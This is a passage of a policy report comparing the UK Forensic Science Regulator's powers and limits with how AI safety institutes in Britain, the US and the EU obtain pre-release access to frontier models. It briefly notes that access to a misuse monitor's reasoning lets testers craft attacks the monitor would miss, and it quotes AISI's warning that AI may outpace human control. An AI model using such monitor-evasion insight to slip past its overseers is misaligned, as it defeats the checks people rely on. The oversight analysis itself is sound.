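He did not publish how many were in each group. Many forces improved in the meantime by training staff, buying suitable software and writing down their methods. The police's national collision investigation network helped them and also began larger validation studies. By July 2025 he had taken no enforcement action. That December Bailey was still comparing the companies with the police and considering how to raise the standard of the weakest, so that the quality of an estimate would not depend on where the collision took place.

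More than two years after the failed tests, the Regulator had identified the providers, got 15 of them to pause and many of the others to improve, and warned the courts. Tully could have done most of that by letter if she had known whom to write to. Only the formal demands for information needed the Act. The inquiry is the clearest case in which a compliance notice might have been justified, because organisations had failed to reassure Pugh about a known risk. He may have decided against issuing notices because so many organisations were in the same position and banning them all would have left the courts without the evidence, but he has not said so publicly.

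### Training officers to recover CCTV footage

Routine recovery of CCTV footage shows the largest gain of any high-volume activity. Front-line officers do most of this work, under the police framework that the Code accepts in place of accreditation. The 2023 survey showed that many forces did not understand the framework, and Pugh said the assistant chief constable who had developed it was "aghast".

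By July 2024, about a year after the basic course became available, more than 71,000 police personnel had completed it. Take-up in nine forces was low enough for the police chiefs and the Regulator to send a reminder. They then told forces that the framework had become a legal requirement and that the Regulator's enforcement powers applied to it. The total reached almost 115,000 in July 2025, and Bailey put it at 120,000 that December.

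These numbers are impressive, but nobody knows how many officers need the course. The police estimated each force's progress by comparing the number trained with the number of staff who had accounts on the national police learning system. Completing the course also doesn't show that an officer can properly recover footage from an unfamiliar recorder. A test of recovered footage would show that, but neither the Regulator nor the police have published one.

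The survey figure for CCTV recovery, which rose from 22% to 59%, is also hard to interpret. Technical audio work can comply through the framework too, yet its figure fell from 9% to 2%. The Regulator attributes the fall to providers choosing the framework over accreditation, so that the survey recorded fewer of them as accredited. If so, the survey may also have undercounted compliance through the framework in CCTV recovery. The training figures are better evidence, and they suggest a real change in what forces did.

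### More reported faults

The number of quality problems referred to the Regulator rose from 115 in the year to July 2023 to 138 the next year and 183 the year after. Bailey told the Lords committee that referrals were arriving at three or four a week, about the same rate as in the last of those years. He was pleased that more of them described near misses, though he gave no figures. In these cases, a provider had caught a mistake before it did any damage and wanted to know whether its remedy was good enough.

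In October 2024, for example, Key Forensic Services, which had once subcontracted drug-driving tests to Synlab, reported an error in its own drug-driving work to the Regulator. For three months it had used the same batch of reference material to set up its instruments and to make the samples that check them. If the batch had been wrong, both would have been wrong by the same amount, and the check would have passed. The error would probably have gone undetected if the company hadn't reported it. An independent review found that no case result was invalid, but the Regulator still added a rule to version 2 of the Code requiring laboratories to use material from different manufacturers, or at least from different lots, for the two purposes.

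Pugh and Bailey both took the referrals as a sign of a healthy culture. As in Tully's time, the rise could also mean more mistakes, and the breakdown does not show which explanation is right. Biology referrals rose from 13 to 46 in the latest year, accounting for 33 of the 45 extra referrals, although biology is among the most compliant fields and the Regulator saw no emerging risk in it. That is consistent with better reporting by laboratories with good systems. But the share of referrals from providers themselves fell from 82% to 77%, because their reports increased by about a quarter while reports from others increased by about two-thirds.

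The Regulator's office could not keep up with referrals. It closed 34 of the 183 new referrals within the year, and at year end 245 were open, including 40 from before July 2022. Providers who report a near miss and hear nothing for a year may not report the next one.

### Few challenges in court

In the year to July 2024, lawyers tried a few times to have evidence excluded because of a declaration of non-compliance, and none succeeded. Pugh told the Lords committee in December 2025 that challenges were still relatively rare. He partly blamed the backlog of criminal cases, and expected more challenges once lawyers had got used to the Code. Judges had told him they were waiting to see what the Court of Appeal would do.

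The backlog plausibly explains the first year or two, since a report written in late 2023 might not reach a jury until 2025 or later. But with about two-thirds of storage-device casework outside the Code, courts must by now have received many declarations of non-compliance. Bailey also said that a declaration of compliance had turned out to mean different things in policing and in law, and that his office was working on wording that would suit both. Lawyers made little use of the earlier rules on expert evidence either. So far, providers that declare non-compliance have had little reason to fear a challenge in court.

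### Did the Act cause the changes?

Pugh told the committee that the Code had changed the outlook of every provider, and that those who had ignored the standards began to take notice, some of them too late. In his last annual report, he wrote that many digital forensics organisations did not step up their efforts until accreditation became a legal requirement. He was well placed to know, but he was also judging his own work.

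Much of the improvement began long before the Act. In the 1980s the state laboratories received simulated cases that their scientists and managers did not know were simulated, and from 1991 the Forensic Science Service built formal quality systems. In her last annual report, Gillian Tully noted significant improvements over the previous six years, including more robust testing of methods and more reliable results, according to Research Professional News' *Gillian Tully calls for ‘concerted government action’ to strengthen UK’s forensic science*. DNA laboratories were accredited years before the Code, and the fingerprint bureaux had already responded to a different law. The Code therefore deserves little credit for most of the activities in the top band.

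The number of accredited organisations followed a similar pattern. It grew by 20 in the six years to 2020, when the Regulator had no powers, and by 21 in the next five years. Growth therefore rose from about three a year to about four, which could easily be due to chance or recovery from the pandemic.

The number of organisations that comply with the Code is more favourable to the Act. It rose from 48 in 2020 to 52 in early 2023, fell to 45 when the new Code took effect, and reached about 62 by the end of 2025. Growth was slow in the last years of the voluntary system and faster under the statutory one, but it seems to have been fastest between 2017 and 2020, after Tully began to require a UKAS assessment against her codes. She had no legal powers then, although the fingerprint law was pending for part of that time.

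A power can also work without being used, because people pay more attention to a letter from someone who can close a laboratory. The 15 forces that stopped estimating speeds fit this idea, as do the forces that trained officers after Pugh told them his powers applied, but neither case proves it. When Tully asked toxicology companies to audit their data after the Randox affair, all of them did, although she had no enforcement powers. Bailey wrote in January 2026 that "few people refuse to talk to the Regulator", and described a way of working that, like Tully's, relies heavily on expert groups, guidance and regular letters.

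There are also signs that the threat is weak. The 11 companies kept estimating speeds. In the 2024 survey, 23 organisations (41% of those lacking the accreditation they needed for specialist video work) had taken none of the listed steps towards getting it. They presumably knew that nobody had received a compliance notice. An enforcement power tends to lose credibility if it is never used, so the Regulator may need to serve at least one notice.

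The effects easiest to credit to the Act and the Code come from particular duties. The Code made every force name a senior officer responsible for quality, so Pugh had somebody to ask about the hidden digital units. The Act overrides confidentiality, so providers could hand over sensitive case files. The Code also turned a neglected police framework into a legal requirement on a fixed date, which gave forces a reason to put tens of thousands of officers through a course.

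A firmer answer would need a comparison with places or organisations that the Act does not cover. Scotland and Northern Ireland are the obvious candidates, but there seem to be no published figures for either that are comparable to the Regulator's surveys. Within England, the National Crime Agency and immigration enforcement are exempt from the Regulator's orders because they are Crown bodies, and Pugh said that neither complied with the Code. We would expect this if the threat of orders mattered, but many police forces that face the threat don't comply either.

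Sexual assault referral centres, where clinicians examine people who report sexual offences, may provide a better test. In spring 2025, about six months before they came under the Code that October, 45 of the 52 units in England and Wales answered a survey about their readiness. None of the 45 had accreditation, and only about 19% had completed the required validation. But 40% had finished the building work they needed to comply, and another 38% had plans for it, which suggests that a legal deadline can prompt spending before it arrives. If the Regulator asks the same units the same questions in a few years, it will have the before-and-after comparison that the police surveys cannot provide.

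## Limits of the statutory regime: staff, money, market and police laboratories

The 2021 Act gave the Regulator powers over roughly 100 organisations but left the Home Office in control of the Regulator's funding. After consulting the Regulator, the Home Secretary may provide whatever staff and facilities the Home Secretary considers necessary, and the Act sets no minimum.

### Staff and money

When Pugh and Bailey appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025, Baroness Northover asked whether 8.4 full-time staff and under £800,000 a year were enough. According to Pugh's last annual report, the budget for 2024–25 was £944,875, which paid for the Regulator and nine staff. Salaries took about £725,000, leaving about £220,000, which is not much for an office that commissions independent scientific reviews.

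By the time of the hearing, Bailey had a team of 14 and about 20% more money. He did not specify which earlier budget he was comparing with. The increase would bring the total to £960,000 if he meant the £800,000 budget, or about £1.13 million if he meant the 2024–25 budget. Either total is around 1% of the value of the commercial market for traditional forensics.

Between 2017–18 and 2024–25, the office's workload grew faster than its staff. Tully had five civil servants and received 84 reports of quality failures in 2017–18, or about 17 per civil servant. In 2024–25 nine staff received 183, or about 20 each, and also had to revise a statutory Code and run investigations. They closed none of the 40 referrals left over from before July 2022. The office now has 14 staff and receives three or four referrals a week, or 11 to 15 a year for each of them, so the latest increase in staff should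 help.

The Code did not yet apply to all 51 forensic science activities when Bailey spoke to the committee, partly because of a shortage of time and resources. Each new activity needs specialists to write its requirements, and the office has to find and organise them. Bailey said the shortage was the only reason, but Pugh left out case review for fear of destroying a fragile group of defence experts.

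Paying for investigations is a harder problem, because nobody can budget for them in advance. Bailey was negotiating with the Home Office for money to complete one, and said there was "no structured mechanism" for getting it. He would not say what the money was for, because that would have revealed part of the investigation. The Home Office is also responsible for the police and runs its own forensic work. It could delay an inquiry by being slow to agree to the cost, though there is no evidence that it has.

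A framework agreement would normally settle such questions by setting out how a public body and its sponsoring department deal with each other, including how the body asks for money. Pugh discovered after taking office that he should have had one. He and the Home Office found the template and drafted an agreement, which was with the Treasury when he left in July 2025. It was still unpublished that December, more than four years after the Act became law, and Bailey asked the Home Office to proceed without further delay.

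Bailey called his legal powers adequate, but would like formal inspection powers so that providers know the Regulator is "not just sitting in London". He also wants penalties scaled to size so that large organisations cannot easily absorb them, though Parliament would first have to create the penalties. A flat fine of £50,000 would be about 0.06% of the combined turnover of Eurofins and Cellmark, but 20% of the income of a firm that earns £250,000 a year. Scaling would work less well for police forces, because the fine would come out of the budget that pays for their forensic work.

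### One dominant company

The Lords committee worried in its 2026 report that the Regulator might be unwilling to impose sanctions on Eurofins, which has more than 80% of the external market (*Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, Parliament's press release on WiredGov). The committee was also concerned about what would happen if Eurofins left the market, according to a barrister's review of the report (Miller, 2026, *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*).

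Toxicology shows why a regulator might hesitate to ban a large provider. In the 2025 survey, six companies and no police forces reported doing toxicology. If the Regulator banned the largest company from testing drivers' blood, the samples would have to go to much smaller rivals. Key Forensic Services, for example, turns over about a fifth as much as Eurofins and Cellmark together. It could not expand quickly just by buying instruments, because the work depends on trained people. Eurofins told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that staff account for over half of its costs. The drugs in the stored blood would break down while the samples waited to be tested.

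Banning a bad laboratory protects the courts from its work, but can push that work to another laboratory that is no better. Something similar happened when a shortage of toxicology capacity led police forces to Synlab.

A compliance notice does not have to ban anything, so the committee's worry applies most to a complete ban on work that Eurofins does in large volumes. No provider of any size had received a notice by July 2025, so there is no evidence yet that the company's size has protected it.

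At the December hearing, Lord Drayson raised the related problem of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. He suggested that costly standards could help the largest and best-funded companies take over a market. Bailey answered that he took no instructions from any one company, consulted widely and had seen no sign of capture. He added that commercial companies were only about a quarter of all providers, so they could not dominate.

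His answer addresses undue influence but not dependence. A Regulator whose judgement is entirely independent of Eurofins can still be unable to do without its laboratories. The one-quarter figure doesn't help much either, because it covers the whole field, and a police force with a large fingerprint bureau cannot take over a toxicology caseload.

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee recommended a market role for the Regulator in 2019, but the Act did not provide one. A witness at the committee's later inquiry said that people had concentrated too much on statutory powers and too little on the rest of the recommendation. Baroness Young, a former regulator of health and social care, said that she had needed to watch the market in that sector because an organisation that had just gone bust would not provide good care for its 800 elderly residents.

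Bailey had not looked into taking on the role and said he would want a report on what powers it required. He thought the Home Office's new director of forensic science would probably end up creating a new market structure, and he doubted that whoever creates a market is best placed to regulate it. Pugh wanted somebody to decide first what the market was for. Deciding that first seems right, but until it happens, nobody is responsible for spotting that a provider is about to fail.

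### Police forces as buyers, competitors and regulated bodies

A police force can send a phone to a company or examine it in its own unit, so it can be either the company's customer or its competitor. The Regulator oversees the force's own forensic work as well as the company's. Pugh, who ran the Metropolitan Police's forensic services for 17 years, admitted to the Lords committee that he had helped to make the police both "provider and buyer". He said this inevitably led to conflicts, and that nobody independently assessed which choice was right. Any chief constable can set up a laboratory, and nobody outside the force examines the investment.

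A police unit that has not paid for accreditation can look cheaper than an accredited company, just as unaccredited companies did. The whole saving may come from not meeting the standard, and the police force that benefits also decides when its unit will be ready for assessment.

Companies depend on the same police budgets. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's written evidence, almost all the money for forensic science comes through the government's settlement with the police, and each chief constable decides how much of the settlement to spend on forensic work. If a company complains about a force's unaccredited unit, it is therefore complaining about a customer.

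Nobody knows how forensic work divides between police and companies. Bailey said the police did about three-quarters of it. Pugh told the same hearing that of the 36 activities under the Code, companies alone did 19, the police alone seven, and both did the other ten. He did not think the police were dominant by volume, since companies handle DNA and toxicology in bulk, while forces do most of the fingerprint and digital work. Lord Stern insisted that most activity was in-house. They were partly counting different things, and none of them had spending figures, which Pugh said he had not seen in his career.

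Forces also find it hard to control their own units. The police inspectorate recommended that each force put all its digital work under its forensic department, which is used to working to quality standards, but Pugh says many forces are still resisting. They duplicate a lot of work too. When Pugh wrote his first annual report, 59 organisations were separately validating methods and drawing up competency frameworks. Bailey agreed that having 43 forces caused duplication, but he thought local needs explained some of it and did not see mergers as a quick solution.

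### Crown bodies and laboratories elsewhere

Pugh asked the committee to press for two changes to the Act, one of which would end Crown bodies' exemption from investigation and enforcement. The National Crime Agency and immigration enforcement produce evidence for the same courts as the police, so it is hard to see why the Regulator should be able to order a police laboratory to stop work but not one of theirs.

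The other, Pugh said, was that the Act as written covers only organisations in England and Wales. A laboratory in Scotland, Northern Ireland or any other country can produce evidence for an English trial without coming under the Regulator. He had dealt with people who gave evidence in England and Wales but whom he could not have acted against because they were based elsewhere. He stressed that he did not want to regulate forensic science in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Presumably the Act could instead cover any provider that produces evidence for a court in England and Wales, although the Regulator would still struggle to enforce an order against a laboratory abroad.

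Bailey supported both changes and raised a newer problem with data that companies store in the cloud, often on servers in other countries. He wanted the law to make clear that the Code applies to this data. Pugh's first statutory annual report had discussed the Act's territorial limits in September 2024, so the Home Office had known about that gap for over a year.

### The cost of accreditation

The Westminster Commission on Forensic Science examined the field for a parliamentary group concerned with miscarriages of justice. Its members told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that more miscarriages were inevitable. They said they had spent much of their time on near misses, in which somebody rescued a case at the last moment. The Commission called accreditation "over-engineered and disproportionate" and said that it stifled disciplines and destabilised the market. It said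 the whole sector was in a "graveyard spiral", a phrase quoted on the committee's inquiry page for its *Forensic science* follow-up.

Matt Gantley of UKAS replied at the December hearing that the smallest accredited provider needs about five days of assessment, which costs around £6,000 a year. The most common requirement, he said, is about 15 days, at around £20,000. He did not consider these costs extortionate. UKAS charges everyone the same rate and says it cannot subsidise a small firm when a large one does the same work.

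These sums are trivial for a company the size of Eurofins. For a defence expert on the £83 an hour that legal aid typically pays, a £6,000 fee is about 72 hours' work, and the other costs of meeting the standard are probably much larger. If the 15% to 20% overhead that large laboratories reported in Tully's time still holds, a company with a turnover of £18 million spends more than £2 million a year on meeting the standard. Gantley was therefore right that UKAS's prices are modest, but the Commission was criticising the whole process.

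Gantley also argued that laboratories choose their own quality systems, so they are responsible for any bureaucracy in them. Bailey partly agreed, and suspected that some organisations over-engineer their systems or respond badly to risk. He said most complaints about the burden were anecdotal and people meant different things by "burden". Several forces had promised him a breakdown of their compliance costs, but by December 2025 he had not received one.

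Small specialists may be the greatest loss. Lord Drayson said witnesses had told the committee that many practitioners had left because their fees did not cover the cost of meeting the requirements. According to Miller, the committee found that outside companies had stopped doing some kinds of biology and toxicology because the work was no longer profitable. In the 2025 survey, only one company reported examining biological material from animals, fewer than in 2023, although not every organisation responded.

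Pugh had little sympathy with the complaint about money. He said the standards had been nearly 20 years in the making, and anyone who wants to do forensic work should find the resources to do it properly. That is reasonable for a police force or a large company, but less so for an expert in a rare specialism, who has to spread the fixed cost of accreditation over a few cases a year. Accreditation is unlikely to be the only cause of the losses, since low fees and irregular demand would make such work precarious anyway.

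UKAS and the Regulator are trying to make the process easier with free training, self-assessment tools and milestones that lead first to compliance with the Code and then to accreditation. For sole practitioners, the Regulator has introduced peer review as an independent check. Bailey accepts that not everyone can achieve accreditation.

### Why version 2 suspended accreditation for crime scenes

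The best evidence for the Commission's charge is the Regulator's own retreat on crime scenes. Police had complained to the Home Secretary about the burden, and Pugh concluded that the existing regulation was "ineffective". He told the Lords committee that the Code was written from a laboratory's point of view and treated a crime scene as if it were a laboratory. An examiner at a burglary has to work in the conditions there, without a laboratory's control over air, surfaces and visitors.

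Much of the waste came from inspecting buildings. Crime scene investigators worked from 149 sites, and each was assessed separately even though every site in a force followed the same procedures. This duplication came from the way the accreditation requirement operated, so Gantley's argument that laboratories create their own bureaucracy does not explain it.

Version 2 of the Code replaces site-by-site accreditation with one accreditation for each forensic department. It also adds requirements specific to scene work, under which examiners must show competence and professional judgement, manage the risk of contamination, and take notes in proportion to the incident. The requirements no longer distinguish between volume crime, such as burglary, and major crime. Forces no longer have to test each batch of swabs and similar products bought as DNA-free, which should save at least £350,000 a year.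 Pugh estimated that the scene changes would save policing about £1 million a year in total, slightly more than his whole budget.

The old accreditation did not fit the new rules, so it could no longer show that a force complied with the Code. Version 2 therefore dropped the accreditation requirement in October 2025 and brings it back in April 2027 on the new basis. Pugh's specialist advisers accepted that 18 months might be too short for some forces, but feared that forces would stop treating accreditation as a priority if they had longer.

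Their fear was well founded, given how forces had treated earlier accreditation deadlines. Forces must still follow the Code during the gap and declare whether they comply, but an outside assessor no longer has to check. The suspension looks justified, because paying for assessments against the wrong requirements makes little sense, but it would be much harder to defend if the 2027 date also slipped.

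The Regulator is also under pressure to cut costs elsewhere. The government wants to reduce the administrative cost of regulation by 25% during this Parliament, and Pugh told the committee that the policy applied to him. The target is not adjusted for how little outside checking a field has had.

### The Lords report of 2026 and the government's response

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (17 February 2026) found that many of the problems the committee had identified in 2019 remained and that some had got worse. The committee cited an analysis of 218 cases in which the Court of Appeal had found convictions unsafe between 2010 and 2016. Forensic evidence made up around a third of the misleading evidence in those cases. This partly answers Richard Fuller's question in 2020 about whether poor forensic work had done harm.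 The analysis doesn't show whether the Act has helped, because all the rulings predate it, and misleading evidence may come from a lawyer's or an expert's interpretation as well as from a laboratory's mistake.

The Justice Gap's *Peers warn miscarriages of justice inevitable after ‘shocking abdication of responsibility’* (2026) reported that the committee also found a backlog of 20,000 digital devices awaiting analysis. The committee blamed the fact that nobody was in charge. Carole McCartney, who wrote the studies of the Regulator with Amoako, had told it that when she approached the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, there was "nobody to talk to". The committee wanted a named minister in each department responsible for forensic science. It also asked the Home Office to make forces publish standard data on their in-house capacity and quality incidents, which could be done before any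 reorganisation.

Shortly before the report appeared, the government published plans for a National Police Service, which would include a national forensic service. The committee welcomed the return to a national system but wanted a "sterile corridor" between the forensic service and the police, on the Scottish model, so that the police could not influence the scientists. Angela Gallop, a forensic scientist who gave evidence to the inquiry, objected in a letter quoted by The Justice Gap that the government's plan placed forensic science "firmly within policing and the prosecution".

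The UK Government published its nine-page *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) on 21 April. Miller describes it as positive in tone but passive in substance.

| What the committee wanted | What the government said, according to Miller |
|---|---|
| A national forensic service | Accepted, with national governance inside the National Police Service |
| A sterile corridor between that service and the police | Cool; it would rely on the Regulator instead |
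| A National Institute for Forensic Science, to assess capacity and protect rare specialisms in the meantime | Largely passed over |
| Legal aid rates for experts at least equal to what prosecutors pay | Deferred; it would talk to defence firms and experts, and suggested a review of rates |
| More detail in the short forensic reports used early in a case | Deferred; it would look into the problems and report to a forensic board |

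The government accepted the reform it was already planning, which will not take full effect until 2034. The interim institute was meant to cover the years before then, when more specialists may leave. In The House's *Forensic science in England and Wales is failing the public*, Lord Mair, who chaired the committee, urged ministers to act before they finished reorganising the police.

In its answer on the sterile corridor, the government proposed to rely on the Regulator to keep police forensic work independent, a task for which the Act was not designed. In Miller's account, the government said the Regulator would "continue to issue and enforce compliance notices", although he had issued none by July 2025. The committee had questioned whether his office, with 14 staff and little money for anything beyond their pay, could challenge a dominant company. The Regulator can order a laboratory to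 validate a method, but he probably has no power over a detective's decision not to request a test.

The new national service could also weaken the Regulator's position. If Parliament makes the service a Crown body, like the National Crime Agency, the Regulator will not be able to investigate it or give it orders unless the law changes. This is an inference from the Act, not a stated plan. To prevent this outcome, the law creating the service would need to deny it the Crown's exemption, as the 2021 Act does for the police.

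## How AI safety institutes get access to models now

AISI has none of the powers that the 2021 Act gave the Regulator. It cannot demand documents from a developer, insist on seeing a model or delay a release, so its legal position resembles Gillian Tully's before 2021. Developers have nevertheless given it considerable access by agreement. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and it saw some of them before their release. CAISI also works by agreement, but the American government can pressure a company that refuses. The European Union's AI Office can order a developer to provide access to a model.

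### What a developer gives AISI

The British arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let AISI test new models before release. The government has since signed general memorandums with several of them, but none is legally binding. AISI and the companies keep the detailed terms of access private, so the best evidence of what AISI receives is what they have published about particular tests.

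At a minimum, testers need to be able to send prompts to a model before its release. Some developers provide much more access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in autumn 2025, and mentions "deep system access". In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI says it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, a version of the model that did not refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of the automated monitor that watches for misuse.

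That kind of access lets a tester read the monitor's reasoning, see why an attack failed, and try a variant that the monitor would miss. A tester with access only to the finished product would have to guess why the attack failed.

No rule sets when access starts or how long it lasts. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that AISI gets "a first look at the models well before deployment", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). But Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, said AISI had only interim results from a compressed testing window for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and could not verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective.

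Narayan disputed this. He said that AISI had evaluated the models and that he could send the committee more detail. Both men may be right, since AISI can test a model without having enough time to test it properly. If a developer keeps adjusting its safeguards until launch, a test of an earlier version doesn't show that the safeguards work at launch. Forensic laboratories face the same problem when they validate a method on one CCTV recorder and then use it on another.

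Results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) often reach the public through the company it has tested. Narayan referred MPs to the developers' safety cards, documents in which a company describes a model's tests and risks. AISI also publishes some evaluations itself, such as a December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, done jointly with its American counterpart. Other findings go to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. When AISI set out its approach in 2024, it planned to publish only a selection of results and said that its tests did not certify a model as safe. There seems to be no public list of which models it has had access to, for how long, and what it had no time to check. UKAS, despite its confidentiality, publishes a schedule of what each accreditation covers.

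A developer that declines to submit a model for testing faces no penalty. In May 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, Wired-Gov reported. Tully had used the same tactic against police forces. But when Anthropic withheld a model in September 2026, the Cabinet Office did not criticise the company and said AISI still worked closely with industry partners, including Anthropic.

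AISI can't act on a bad result either. Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop a model from being released, and Narayan agreed.

### The American framework

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to their major new models before and after release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews too.

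President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a "voluntary framework" under which the government can see top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration has not made the framework public. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described growing unease about this secrecy, and The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information in early November. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a company must hand over or what the government may do with it.

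"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company that allowed three days would stay within it. The shorter period could make testers much more likely to miss a serious flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that they need ten days on average to find a certain flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. Their chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/10), or 26% in three days, 63% in ten and 95% in thirty.

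The order leaves companies free to refuse, but the government has other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This cut off foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the models until 1 July. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

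Sources quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, said that by July the administration was also deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That may go too far, because nobody has shown that the export controls were punishment for refusing to share a model. But a company that has just lost its foreign customers for nearly three weeks has good reason to agree to the next request. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the order reinforces the state's claim to assess a model before anyone else. That claim later caused trouble for AISI.

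### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025 these developers have had to test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

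Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including to source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the Regulator, which cannot fine anyone, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a demand. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

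The Act does not make developers wait for approval, and its duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market. The AI Office is therefore better placed to investigate a model after release than to test it beforehand, although AISI values pre-release access most. The enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026, so there is little experience of how developers respond to them.

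Access can be hard to get without such powers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Because ENISA lacks the AI Office's powers, its experience is little evidence of whether those powers work.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
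|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreements with developers | Agreements and the 2026 framework | The AI Act |
| Timing | Before release, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release under the framework | Mainly after release |
| If a developer refuses | No legal penalty | No licence requirement, but the government can restrict exports | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Power to stop a model | None | None of its own | The Commission can order restriction, withdrawal or recall |

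### The British bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The Tony Blair Institute described a bill being drafted to address frontier AI's risks to public safety, and ministers spoke of turning the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill. By July 2026, when Starmer was about to leave office, Narayan was arguing that the voluntary route worked, though he did not rule out a statute "at some point".

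In 2013 ministers similarly said that forensic science regulation was working without a statute, and they did not support a law through Parliament until 2021.

Andy Burnham's government has sounded more willing to legislate but has not committed to a duty to hand over models. Narayan (2026), who now attends Cabinet, wrote to the business committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day mostly concerned cyber defence. The government said it would explore whether its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help with reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

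On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, which the government published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. In the second, they warned that unless something changed, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain about this too.

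If the directors are right, access shortly before release may come too late, because the company will already have used the model to help develop its successor. This is an inference from the letter, but the problem would weaken any voluntary or compulsory arrangement tied to the release date.

Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' claims, and AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts who verify the claims might work inside the AI companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents his statement as a call for nations to act together, and Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation. Three days later, a Foreign Office minister confirmed in the parliamentary exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026) that AISI continued to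 test the most capable models before deployment.

### Ten gaps

The same business committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had published its own assessment, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it "is not a regulator". In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

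The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Half of them concern what the government can find out:

- no statutory power to get access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

Three of the five gaps are about control. The government has no power to restrict or halt a model, there are too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back. The other two gaps are that people harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress, and that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

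Tully faced several of these gaps too, but she had a written standard that assessors could hold a laboratory to. Without agreed thresholds, AISI can report that a model completed a simulated cyberattack, but the developer can reply that this is acceptable, and AISI has no official document to cite against it. The missing definition of what is acceptable may therefore be the most basic of the ten gaps, and the government could start to fill it without legislation.

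The committee says AISI's work has depended on cooperation and on access to talented people, and that both need protecting. It also accepts that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

### Have developers kept their promises?

Doubts began within months of Bletchley Park. By May 2024 the science committee was worried by press reports that AISI had been unable to test some of the models it had been promised, according to Computer Weekly. Access then improved. The main documented cases since are these:

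| When | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | AISI tested both before release and published results |
| April 2026 | Mythos preview | AISI had access and published an evaluation |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI tested it, but could not verify the final configuration |
| By July 2026 | Fable 5; Mythos 5 | AISI had a compressed testing window |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it without giving it to AISI first |
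| About the same time | GPT-6 Astra | AISI tested it before release |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | The White House reportedly asked the companies to hold them back from AISI |
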